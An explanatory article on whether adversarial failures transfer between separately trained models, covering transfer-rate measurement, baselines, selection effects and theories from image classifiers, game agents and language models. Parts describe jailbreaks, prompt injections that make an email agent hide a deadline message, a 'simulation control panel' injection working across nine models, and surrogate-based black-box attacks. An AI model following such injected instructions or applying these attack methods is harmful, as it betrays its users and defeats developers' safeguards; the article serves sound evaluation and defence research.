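# Do failures found in one trained AI model carry over to independently trained ones?

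## What it means for a failure to transfer, and how transfer is measured

A machine-learning model that does well on average can still fail on particular inputs, and those inputs sometimes make a separately trained model fail too. Researchers call this *transfer* and have studied it longest in image classifiers, programs that assign pictures to categories. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with showing in 2014 that pictures altered to fool one classifier often fool a second one too. Researchers have since looked for transfer in game-playing agents and in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Transfer matters most to people who have to judge a model they can't look inside, because failures found in other models may be among the few clues they have.

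A maze makes the question concrete. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched for mazes that defeat navigation agents, programs that learn to find a goal while seeing the maze from the inside. The agents matched people on average, yet the search turned up surprisingly simple mazes in which they failed to find the goal. Now put a second, separately trained agent into one of those mazes. If it finds the goal, the first agent's failure may have been an accident of its own training. If it fails too, the two agents may share a weakness, or the second one may simply fail in a lot of mazes. (In that study the failures did carry over, even to agents with quite different designs.)

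The maze is a *failure case*, meaning a specific input, situation or opponent on which a trained model does something its designers would count as wrong. The *source model* is the agent on which the tester found the failure case, and the *target model* is the agent tested on it next. Failure cases may transfer easily from model A to model B but hardly at all from B to A. For this reason, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) treats each ordered pair of its 60 detectors of manipulated face images as a separate test, which gives 3,540 pairs for each attack method.

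### How separate is "independently trained"?

A neural network consists of many adjustable numbers, called its *weights*. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. The computer generates the starting weights, and often the order of the examples, from a number called the *random seed*. Two networks count as independently trained if their training runs differ in at least the seed. When only the seed differs, the networks end up with different weights but usually similar scores.

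In *reinforcement learning*, the method behind many game-playing and navigation agents, the model acts in an environment and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Here the seed also affects the training data. A classifier learns from the same fixed pictures whatever its starting weights, but an agent gathers its own experience as it trains. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that the starting weights alone affect which situations the agent meets, so two agents trained for the same game could conceivably rely on quite different features of the screen.

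Besides the random seed, two runs can differ in training data, architecture (the layout of the network's layers and connections), training algorithm, and developer. These differences may not form a scale of increasing distance from the source model, but Huang and colleagues found some evidence of one. Input changes computed on an agent trained with the target's own algorithm did more damage than changes computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm, though the latter still worked in most games.

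Mamede and colleagues built one deepfake detector for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (an earlier round of training on another task) and five sets of training images. They could then compare pairs of detectors that shared one factor with pairs that did not, while holding the other factors fixed. Failures transferred more between detectors that shared any of the factors. Under one method of attack, sharing the exact architecture had the largest effect, adding about 22 percentage points to the success rate. Under the other, the largest effects came from shared pretraining, which added about 21 points, and shared training data, which added about 19. So stating that the target has a different architecture does little to describe the distance between two models unless one also knows what else they have in common and how the tester looked for failures.

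Models from different developers may be less independent than they seem, and outsiders know least about how these models differ. Two companies may have trained on much of the same web text, tuned their models with similar feedback from human raters, and used the same basic architecture, the transformer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists these overlaps as possible reasons why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to err on the same forecasting questions and in the same direction. A developer can also train a model on another model's answers. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) did this using only answers to harmless requests, and attacks then transferred more readily between the two models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally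 that organisational and architectural labels are weak proxies for independence. That seems right, and it means that testing models from several companies does not provide the same number of independent tests.

### What the failure cases look like, and what the tester can see

Some failure cases are ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong, while others are designed to cause a failure. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. For an image, the tester calculates whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would push the classifier towards a wrong answer, then changes all the pixels at once, often by too little for a person to notice. An *adversarial policy* is an agent trained to make one particular opponent fail rather than to play well in general.

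For language models, the failure case is usually a text. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions, hidden in material an AI agent reads, that diverts the agent from its user's task. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a document or web page rather than the user's prompt. In an example from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email in the inbox instructs the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

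The failure cases a tester can find depend on their access to the model. With *white-box* access, the tester has the weights and can calculate perturbations directly. With *grey-box* access, the tester can run the network on any input but cannot read its weights. With *black-box* access, the tester sees only what the deployed system puts out, including the effect of any filters the developer has placed around the network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access more broadly, as any arrangement in which auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. In that paper, grey-box access begins with a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words.

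Transfer lets a tester look for failures in a model they cannot inspect. The tester finds failure cases in a *surrogate*, a model that is open to inspection, and tries them on the closed model. Casper and colleagues list such transfer-based attacks among the techniques available to an auditor who can only query the system, while attacks that follow the target's own gradients (the calculation behind perturbations) require more access.

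### Same case, same idea, same kind of flaw

People use the word "transfer" for results that answer different questions. In *exact transfer*, the same maze, altered picture or prompt that made one model fail also makes the target fail, with no changes or further search. A test of exact transfer shows whether a list of known failures from one model can be used directly against another. The test takes little effort to run and its results are hard to manipulate, but a failure case can easily fail to transfer for trivial reasons. For example, a prompt injection that imitates the format of one company's system messages may do nothing on another company's model, even though that model would have followed the same instruction in its own format.

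In *strategy transfer*, the general idea behind the failure works on the target after a person or a search program adapts the details. Dziemian and colleagues found a clear example in a public contest, where 63 successful injections, differing by little more than a few words, all told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these injections worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Measuring strategy transfer shows whether a weakness known from one model gives a tester a head start on the next. Any result has to include how much adapting was needed, because if the tester rewrote the prompt 500 times, the rewriting may explain the success.

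NIST calls an attack "transferable" only if it works on models other than the one it was found on, and "universal" if it works across many different requests. An attack can therefore be universal without being transferable. A single jailbreak phrase may get one model to discuss every forbidden topic but fail on all other models.

In a fresh search, the tester starts from nothing on the target and finds the same kind of flaw that another tester found on the source. This is evidence about whether a way of building models produces a certain weakness, but it is not transfer in the strict sense, because nothing passes from one model to the other. The results can differ greatly from those of exact transfer. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, a step-by-step method of computing perturbations fooled the network it was run on in more than 99 percent of cases. Only 13 percent of the pictures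 that fooled one network in this way also fooled a second copy of the same design, trained with different starting weights and a different order of examples. Almost every picture had a damaging perturbation for each network, but the perturbations were mostly different. A tester who ran only the replay would have concluded that the two copies had little in common, although they were equally fragile. Fresh searches alone would have revealed that fragility, but not whether a defence against one list of pictures would help with the other.

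An evaluator needs working access to the target to run a fresh search, but testing for exact transfer requires only enough access to try a list of inputs once.

### Measuring it

The *transfer rate* is the share of a source model's failure cases that also make the target model fail. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls it the "fooling rate" and describes it as the field's most popular measure. If P altered inputs fool the source and Q of those also fool the target, the rate is Q/P.

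This fraction depends on its denominator. The 13 percent from Kurakin and colleagues is a share of only those pictures that the first network classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it. When they gave the second network all of the altered pictures, it got 32 percent wrong. The 32 percent is higher because it includes pictures that the network would have misclassified even unaltered, not because transfer was stronger. Networks of this design misclassify about 22 percent of unaltered pictures.

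Some definitions take such errors out explicitly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the rate as a conditional probability, which for an original input x and its altered version x′ comes to:

P( B is wrong on x′, given that A and B were both right on x and A is wrong on x′ )

Without the conditions, the figure would also depend on the accuracy of the two models and on how well the attack worked on A, so rates could not be compared across experiments. Mamede and colleagues instead include every picture that the target had classified correctly, whether or not its altered version fooled the source. Their "attack success rate" is therefore lower when the attack works poorly on the source. Both choices are defensible, but a 20 percent rate under one is not comparable to a 20 percent rate under the other.

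A transfer rate also needs a comparison: the target's failure rate on comparable inputs that nobody chose for causing failures. For a maze, that means random mazes from the same generator. For a perturbed picture, it can mean the same picture with random noise of the same size. For a jailbreak, it can mean the bare forbidden request. This last baseline is not always zero. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak at all to three open models. By one of their automated judges, the model Vicuna-7B gave a harmful answer to 24 percent of them, and the other two to none. A jailbreak that "transfers" to Vicuna a quarter of the time has achieved nothing that asking would not. The transfer rate divided by this base rate gives a ratio that shows how much worse than usual the target does on the source's failure cases. (Comparisons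 of ordinary mistakes, where two models may pick the same wrong answer by luck, need a further correction for chance agreement.)

The remaining number is how often a failure case still works when the tester reruns it on its source model. Studies leave this number out most easily. For a standard image classifier it is 100 percent, because the same picture yields the same answer every time. Language models normally draw each word at random from a range of likely ones, so a model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

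Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has found 1,000 failure cases on model A. When the tester runs these cases again on A, it fails on 600 of them. Model B fails on 300, so the transfer rate is 30 percent. B fails on 5 percent of comparable inputs that nobody selected, which would be about 50 cases in 1,000, so it fails on A's cases six times as often as usual. The 30 percent should also be compared with A's own 60 percent on the rerun, rather than with 100 percent. By that measure, B fails on the cases half as often as A does. The next table, also invented, keeps the transfer rate at 30 percent and changes B's usual failure rate and A's failure rate on the rerun.

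| Transfer rate, A to B | B's rate on comparable inputs | A's rerun rate | Ratio to B's usual rate | Ratio to A's rerun rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 60% | 6 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 5% | 30% | 6 | 1 |

Suppose model B fails on 30 percent of the cases where model A failed. If B also fails on 30 percent of all other inputs, there is no evidence of transfer. But if A fails on only 30 percent of the same cases when they are rerun, B is as vulnerable to them as A is, and it would be misleading to report that "only 30 percent transferred."

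The ratio to B's usual rate is the least certain of these figures because it divides by a small number. If the tester estimated B's usual rate of 5 percent from 100 inputs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 percent, so the ratio of six could be anywhere from about 3 to 14.

A rate for one pair of models also understates what a tester with many surrogates can do. Averaged over source models, the attacks of Mamede and colleagues succeeded against a target 7 percent of the time with one method and 20 percent with the other. When they instead used the best source and method for each picture, excluding every source that had the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images, the success rate was 64 percent. This is an upper bound, because they chose the best combination after seeing the results. A real attacker would have to try every version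 on the target to do the same.

All of the measures also depend on the tester's rule for what counts as a failure. The rule is obvious for mislabelled pictures but not for jailbreaks, where automated judges disagree widely. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and scored the answers in several ways. The success rate was 96 percent when they checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7 percent when a language model also graded the answers for specific and convincing content. Many of the supposed successes on one model were just the request translated back into English. Two models scored under different rules may appear to differ, or to share a weakness, only because of the scoring. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about relative safety rest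 on mismatched comparisons of this sort.

### Lucky successes and borrowed ideas

Testers keep the attempts that worked. If a prompt has probability p of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a prompt that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. A tester who records that success as a failure case has shown that the model can fail there, but the prompt will work again only about once in a hundred tries, on the source model or on any similar one. More tries also make it more likely that a judge that sometimes reports success wrongly will do so at least once. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the model Llama 2 each of 50 plain harmful requests 100 times, the refusal-phrase check found at least one success for every request, and the stricter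 judge found at least one for half of them.

This selection distorts transfer figures in two directions. If many of the collected attacks succeeded on the source model by luck, the transfer rate will be low, and the source's failures will look more specific to it than they are. But the collected attacks will also look much more effective than the full set of attempts, because the tester has already discarded those that never worked on any model. A success rate measured on attacks that have each succeeded once is therefore not an estimate of how often a new attempt will succeed.

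Rerunning every case on its source with fresh samples deals with much of the problem, provided that source and target get the same number of tries. Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and distinguished the average score, which they call the jailbreak's strength, from the best score, which they call its success. The two can differ widely. If a prompt works one time in ten on both models, it has about a 65 percent chance of working at least once in ten tries, so a target given ten tries will look much more vulnerable than a source given one.

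The other distortion comes from the testers. Someone who has just beaten one model with a fake control panel will try a fake control panel on the next. If it works, both models are recorded as sharing that weakness, while weaknesses that nobody thought to test on either model go unrecorded. Dziemian and colleagues warn that contestants who adapted what had worked elsewhere "may inflate" the apparent transfer in their data, and that contestants may also have written similar texts because they knew the same published tricks. Hiding the models' names, as the contest did, does not prevent this, because a tester can still reuse an idea from one unnamed model on another. Using separate teams that do not communicate would help, as would an automated search that starts from scratch on each model.

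One contestant wrote all 63 simulation texts, so their successes are not independent discoveries of a common flaw. The nine models did fail, which matters to anyone running an agent on one of them. But the results cannot show how likely it is that a failure someone else found using a different idea would also transfer.

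## Mathematical arguments for and against shared failures

Two networks trained from different seeds have quite different weights, yet an input computed from the weights of one can make the other fail. A theory of transfer has to explain why this happens and why it often doesn't. Most of the mathematics concerns adversarial perturbations of classifiers, where the change to the input has a definite size and direction. A maze or a rival player can also make a model fail, but neither has a size or direction in this sense, so the formulas below apply to those failures only by analogy.

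### Why a push against one model also pushes another

Training lowers a model's *loss*, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. An attacker tries to raise it. For a given picture, the *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. These numbers form an arrow in the space of all possible pictures. The arrow points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise.

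Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out from this how much damage a borrowed perturbation does. Let s be the source's gradient and t the target's gradient for the same picture. The attacker knows only s and may move the picture a distance ε (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · t, the sum of the products of matching entries. The change that hurts the source most is a step of length ε along the source's own gradient, δ = ε s/‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of s. Putting this into δ · t gives:

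rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (s · t)/‖s‖ = ε ‖t‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker, who has the target's weights, would instead step along t and raise the loss by ε‖t‖, so cos θ is the fraction of that increase that carries over.

Suppose the target's gradient has length 2, the attacker may move the picture by 0.5, and the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.3. A white-box attack raises the target's loss by 1.0, and a transferred one raises it by 0.3. The transferred attack would need a step about 3.3 times as long to raise the loss by 1.0. The transfer rate also depends on how much the loss must rise to change the target's answer, so a cosine of 0.3 does not imply a transfer rate of 30 percent. If a rise of 0.2 is enough on every picture, every perturbation transfers, and if every picture needs a rise of 0.5, none does. A cosine of 0.3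 is also well above chance, since two random directions in the space of 784-pixel pictures typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative.

The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, which does not depend on the source. A target with a steep loss is easy to damage from almost any source, so a high transfer rate may mean only that the target is fragile. Demontis and colleagues add that transfer depends on how much the source's loss would change if the source were retrained on a fresh sample of data, because an attack tuned to the peculiarities of one training run is unlikely to work on another.

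They tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, training the source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images. The higher the cosine between two models, the closer the transferred damage came to the white-box damage. Sources that had learned smoother functions produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when trained on a fifth of the data. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app.

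The derivation treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only for small steps or smooth functions. In a related experiment, where the attacker tampered with the training data, Demontis and colleagues found that transferred attacks sometimes did more damage than white-box ones, which is impossible under the formula. This happened because the search found a better solution on a smoother source model than it could find on the target itself. The formula's practical use is also limited because a tester who cannot see the target's gradient cannot calculate the cosine.

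Some recent theory measures the distance between weights instead. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) derives a bound on transfer from how far apart two models' weights and training data are, and in its experiments attack success fell sharply as the weights moved apart. But in federated learning, many participants jointly train one shared model, so their weights are comparable to begin with, unlike those of networks trained from separate seeds. Reordering a network's internal units can move its weights far from their original values without changing its answer to any input.

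### Fragile clues in the data

The gradient formula does not explain why the gradients of two separately trained networks should point in similar directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the similarity to the data. In the paper, a *feature* is any number computed from a picture. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero, where y is the correct label of picture x. It is *robustly* useful if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. It helps the network classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can use it to mislead the network.

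A faint texture common in photographs of cats might be such a feature. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor ears over texture. If two networks learn from the same kind of photographs, both are likely to pick up the texture, and a perturbation that imitates it will cause both to misclassify the image.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled each picture with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks from scratch on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Guessing would score 10 percent. The new networks scored 63.3 percent when the false class was random, and 43.7 percent when each class always received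 the same false label.

The lower figure is more convincing. With random labels, the new network learns almost nothing from the visible content of the pictures, although a little useful information can leak through. When the false labels are fixed, the visible content trains the network towards the wrong answer, because every picture that looks like a dog is labelled "cat". The network can then score well on real cats only by learning from the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain information about cats.

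To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the collection with fixed false labels, which they had made using one network. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by that network's perturbations. This would be expected if transfer depends on models picking up the same fragile features, though five architectures are a small sample.

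They also conceded that some perturbations may work in other ways. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how many do. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in the random seed, and measured how far each perturbation moved the average output of those four. If the average hardly moved, they classed the failure as an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one particular set of weights. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 3 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, about 40 percent of the successful perturbations moved the average output less than a tenth as far as the usual gap between unaltered pictures of the two classes. With changes of up to 8 steps, the figure was 0.2 percent. A tester who looks for the smallest change that works will therefore tend to collect failures specific to the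 network being attacked.

The training method also matters. When Crawford and colleagues trained networks with a technique that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly, the share of perturbations with little effect on other seeds fell from about 40 to 16 percent at 3 steps.

These percentages cannot show that shared features cause transfer, because Crawford and colleagues sorted the failures by their effect on other networks. Two further experiments provide better evidence. The researchers used a method devised by Preetum Nakkiran to compute perturbations that fooled one network without changing the others' answers, then repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The new networks scored 11.3 percent with random labels and 7.8 percent with fixed ones, about what guessing would achieve, so they learned nothing useful about the classes from perturbations that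 did not transfer. Ordinary perturbations had given 62.0 and 33.4 percent in the same laboratory.

In the other experiment, they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures. About 95 percent of ordinary perturbations still produced the false answer, but for 86 percent of those designed not to transfer, the network gave the correct answer again. This suggests a simple check for a tester who has only the source model. If a failure disappears when the picture is slightly cropped, it is probably specific to that model. Crawford and colleagues point out that this check depends on the network having been trained with the same random alterations.

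### How networks store features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer an account of what happens inside the networks. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions to store them in. They manage this by giving features overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

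a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where a_j is the strength of feature j, v_j is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive and the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that never occurs naturally, so that the interference adds up to a false reading.

How the directions overlap depends on which features tend to occur together in the training data. Networks trained on similar data should therefore have similar patterns of interference and similar weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues built small artificial networks in which they could control the interference pattern. As the patterns of two networks became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5 to 98 percent. The perturbations their theory predicted also closely matched those found by search, with cosines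 of 0.92 to 0.97. They found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers too, but they showed near-complete control over transfer only in the artificial networks. They describe superposition as sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

*Adversarial training*, in which developers train a network on perturbed inputs so that it learns to resist them, should help if it removes fragile features that cause shared failures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference between features in an ordinary network as in a resistant one. But resistant networks do not necessarily fail independently. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the parts of an image to which different classifiers remain sensitive. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers,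 and also between an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. It was consistently positive among adversarially trained classifiers, even across architectures, and failures transferred more readily among them. A plain attack transferred about as well among these classifiers as a method designed for transfer.

A plausible reason is that a network that can't use fragile features has fewer ways to solve the task. If so, two developers who adopt the same defence may each get a model with fewer failures, but the two models may have more of those failures in common.

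### Overlapping directions, and a dataset without transfer

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies transfer by counting the directions in which an input can be shifted to make a network err. Two networks would seldom share a direction if each had only one, but an overlap becomes more likely as the number of directions grows.

Geometry partly determines how many mutually perpendicular changes to an input can each cause an error. Tramèr and colleagues proved that if each change must achieve at least a share α of the greatest possible rise in loss, the largest number of such changes is 1/α², rounded down, and never more than the number of pixels. If 30 percent of the greatest rise is enough to cause an error, that number is 11.

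They then looked for these directions in networks trained to read handwritten digits. On average, a simple fully connected network (the source) had about 44 perpendicular directions that caused an error, and about 25 of them also worked on a second, deeper network (the target). Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99 percent of the time and the target 89 percent. Convolutional networks, the kind more often used for images, overlapped less. About 15 directions worked on the source and 2 of those worked on the target, but mixtures fooled the target 63 percent of the time.

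Distances to each classifier's *decision boundary*, the surface at which its answer changes, help explain these rates. In one comparison, the source's boundary lay on average 1.64 units from a picture in the direction of attack, and the target's boundary was at most another 0.32 units away. The attacker's step was 5 units long, so it crossed both. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap between the boundaries to 0.63 units, which was still far too little to stop the attack. Part of the transfer in these experiments comes from the large step, which, if spread evenly, would change every pixel by about 18 percent of the range from black to white.

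Some failures need no source model at all. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted every picture a short way along it, towards the other digit. People could still read the digits, but the accuracy of four kinds of classifier fell:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
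| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Failures of this kind come from the task and the data, so finding the same one in two models is weak evidence that the models are similar in other ways.

Two accurate but fragile models for the same task do not necessarily share failures, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a dataset they built. They compared a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixels, with a quadratic one, which can also multiply pairs of pixels. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, perturbations transferred between the two classifiers at a rate above 60 percent. The researchers then allowed negative pixel values and altered two pixels in the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of these two pixels identifies the digit perfectly, but only the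 quadratic classifier can use it.

After training on these pictures, both classifiers were still easy to fool. Altering the signs of the two centre pixels fooled the quadratic classifier but had no effect on the linear one, and the perturbations that fooled the linear classifier had no effect on the quadratic one. The attacks did not transfer because the classifiers relied on different features of the same pictures. We cannot infer from one artificial dataset how often this happens in practice, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves like it. The example does show that shared training data is not enough for transfer, and that the models must also have learned to use the same parts of the data.

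### Attacks on the input and attacks on the representation

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that two networks can behave identically and still have different weaknesses, depending on where the attacker intervenes. A network turns its input into a *representation*, a list of H numbers, and computes its answer from that. In their simplified model, the output is f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation of input x and w is a list of fixed weights.

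A second network can store the same information in a different form. Let Q be any invertible H-by-H matrix, which might rotate, stretch or reflect the representation. The second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. Its output is wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x), which equals w · φ(x) because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The two networks therefore agree on every input, so a perturbation of the input does the same harm to both.

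To attack the representation instead, someone with access to the inside of the network adds a change δ directly to the list of H numbers. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, meaning that Q leaves the weights w unchanged.

For example, let H = 2 and w = (1, 0), and suppose the first network represents some input as (3, 1), so its output is 3. Adding δ = (−4, 0) changes the output to −1, which reverses the network's answer. Let Q be a quarter turn. The second network then has weights (0, −1) and represents the same input as (1, −3), so its output is also 3. Adding the same δ changes the representation to (−3, −3), but the output is still 3.

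Gupta and colleagues also calculate what happens for a typical Q, assuming it is a random rotation or reflection. The strongest attack of a given size on the first network points along w. The harm this attack does to the second network, divided by the harm it does to the first, is R = w · (Qw)/‖w‖², the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Demontis and colleagues derived the same quantity for the input instead of the representation.

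In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. R averages zero, and when it is negative, which is half the time, the attack pushes the second network's output the opposite way. Ignoring the sign, R averages about √(2/(πH)), where H is the network's width. For the tested language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, H is 4,096 and the average is 0.012, so about 1 percent of the damage carries over.

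Only the chance of a large ratio falls exponentially with H, although Gupta and colleagues describe the harm itself as falling "exponentially". The probability that R exceeds t in size is at most 2·exp(−(H−1)t²/2), which is less than three in a billion for t = 0.1 and H = 4,096. The average size of R falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√H, so making the representation four times as wide only halves it.

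### Testing the distinction

The first test used ten image classifiers of the same design (ResNet-18), trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds to about 95 percent accuracy. Gupta and colleagues took 20 pictures from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make one network, the source, assign all of them to another class. Perturbations applied to the pictures worked on the other networks about as well as on the source, or slightly less well. Those applied to an internal layer worked on the source but seldom on the others, except for some transfer at the earliest layer they tried. Neither stronger perturbations nor optimising against up to seven networks at once improved the transfer of internal attacks. The test isolates the effect of the point of attack well because the networks differ only in seed, but it covers only 20 pictures and one pair of classes. The permitted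 perturbations were also large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit, 0.25, would allow plainly visible changes.

Gupta and colleagues tested language models with *soft prompts*. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt supplies such lists directly, so nobody could type it into a chatbot. Using eight models in all, they optimised soft prompts of 80 lists to make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried each prompt on other models of the same width. The prompts hardly ever worked on another model. They were also unreliable on the model they were optimised on, with results that varied widely over five repetitions, so weak attacks may partly explain the failure to transfer.

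A further experiment addresses much of that worry. Gupta and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters further on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 related models. The soft prompts were just as erratic, yet many worked as well on the other related models as on the source model. The models' internal representations were nearly parallel, with average cosines above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. This fits the theory, since Q changes almost nothing when two models share most of their training. Because of that shared training, the 13 models were not independently trained in the sense used here.

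The similarity of representations from truly separate training runs is harder to predict. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, in simplified linear networks, this similarity depends on how noisy the data is and how many examples each network sees. Real networks may be more alike than a random rotation implies but less alike than the 13 Llama models.

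The last set of tests used 16 vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Gupta and colleagues searched for a string of text that would make two of the models comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it, then tried the string on the other 14 without showing them a picture. Some strings succeeded every time on a new model, but a single string's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the other models. The rate tended to be higher on models built around the same language model as the two used in the search.

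Image jailbreaks are harder for the theory to explain, because earlier researchers had failed to make them transfer between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts like an attack on the model's internal representation. A component called a projector translates the picture into the language model's internal format, and each model's projector does this differently. In support, they left out the projector and optimised the translated picture directly against the language model, and these attacks did transfer.

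The experiment makes the projector a likely cause of the failed transfer, but the argument departs from the mathematical definitions, in which a picture is part of the input x and attacks on the input are supposed to transfer. If an input attack that fails to transfer can be reclassified as an attack on the representation, the rule is hard to refute. It seems simpler to say that the models compute similar functions of text and different functions of unusual pictures.

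The main gap in the theory is that the proof that input attacks transfer perfectly assumes both networks give the same output for every possible input, which no two separately trained networks do. Two classifiers that are each 95 percent accurate can disagree on as many as 10 percent of ordinary test pictures, and attackers look for inputs quite unlike those on which the networks learned to agree. The mathematics therefore allows input attacks to transfer but does not guarantee it, which is compatible with the range from 0 to 100 percent for a single text. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. How closely two networks agree on strange inputs depends on the features each has learned, and nobody can yet calculate that agreement in advance for real networks.

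## Small input changes tested on retrained image classifiers and game-playing agents

Researchers have no way to calculate in advance how well a perturbation will transfer, so they measure it. They compute a perturbation on one network, train another network with something changed, and apply the same perturbation to the new one. The change may be as small as new starting weights or as large as a different game. Transfer is usually weaker when the two networks have less in common. But the size of the perturbation and the method used to compute it can matter just as much, so many published transfer rates are hard to compare.

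### New training pictures and new layer sizes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran their transfer tests on MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would make a given network misread it. On average, the pixels changed by about 6 percent of the range from black to white. To test whether the resulting failures depend on the training pictures, they split the 60,000 training pictures into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and a third network, with the same layer sizes as one of these, on the second half.

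The table shows how many perturbed test images a network misclassified when the perturbation came from one of the other networks. Each pair of figures gives one result for each direction of transfer between two networks.

| What differs between the networks | Smallest perturbations | Perturbations enlarged to 10% of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes | 6% and 26% | 96% and 98% |
| Training pictures | 6% and 8% | 27% and 43% |
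| Both | 5% and 8% | 22% and 50% |
| (Random noise of the same size) | 2–3% | 3% |

The smallest perturbations did little harm to a network trained on other pictures, beyond the errors the networks already made on about 2 percent of unaltered test pictures. The search for a perturbation stops as soon as the picture crosses the decision boundary of the network being attacked, so a second network whose boundary lies slightly further away still classifies the picture correctly. Enlarged perturbations caused errors on between a fifth and a half of the pictures, compared with 3 percent for noise. The two halves of the training data had no pictures in common, so the networks cannot have acquired the weakness by memorising the same examples.

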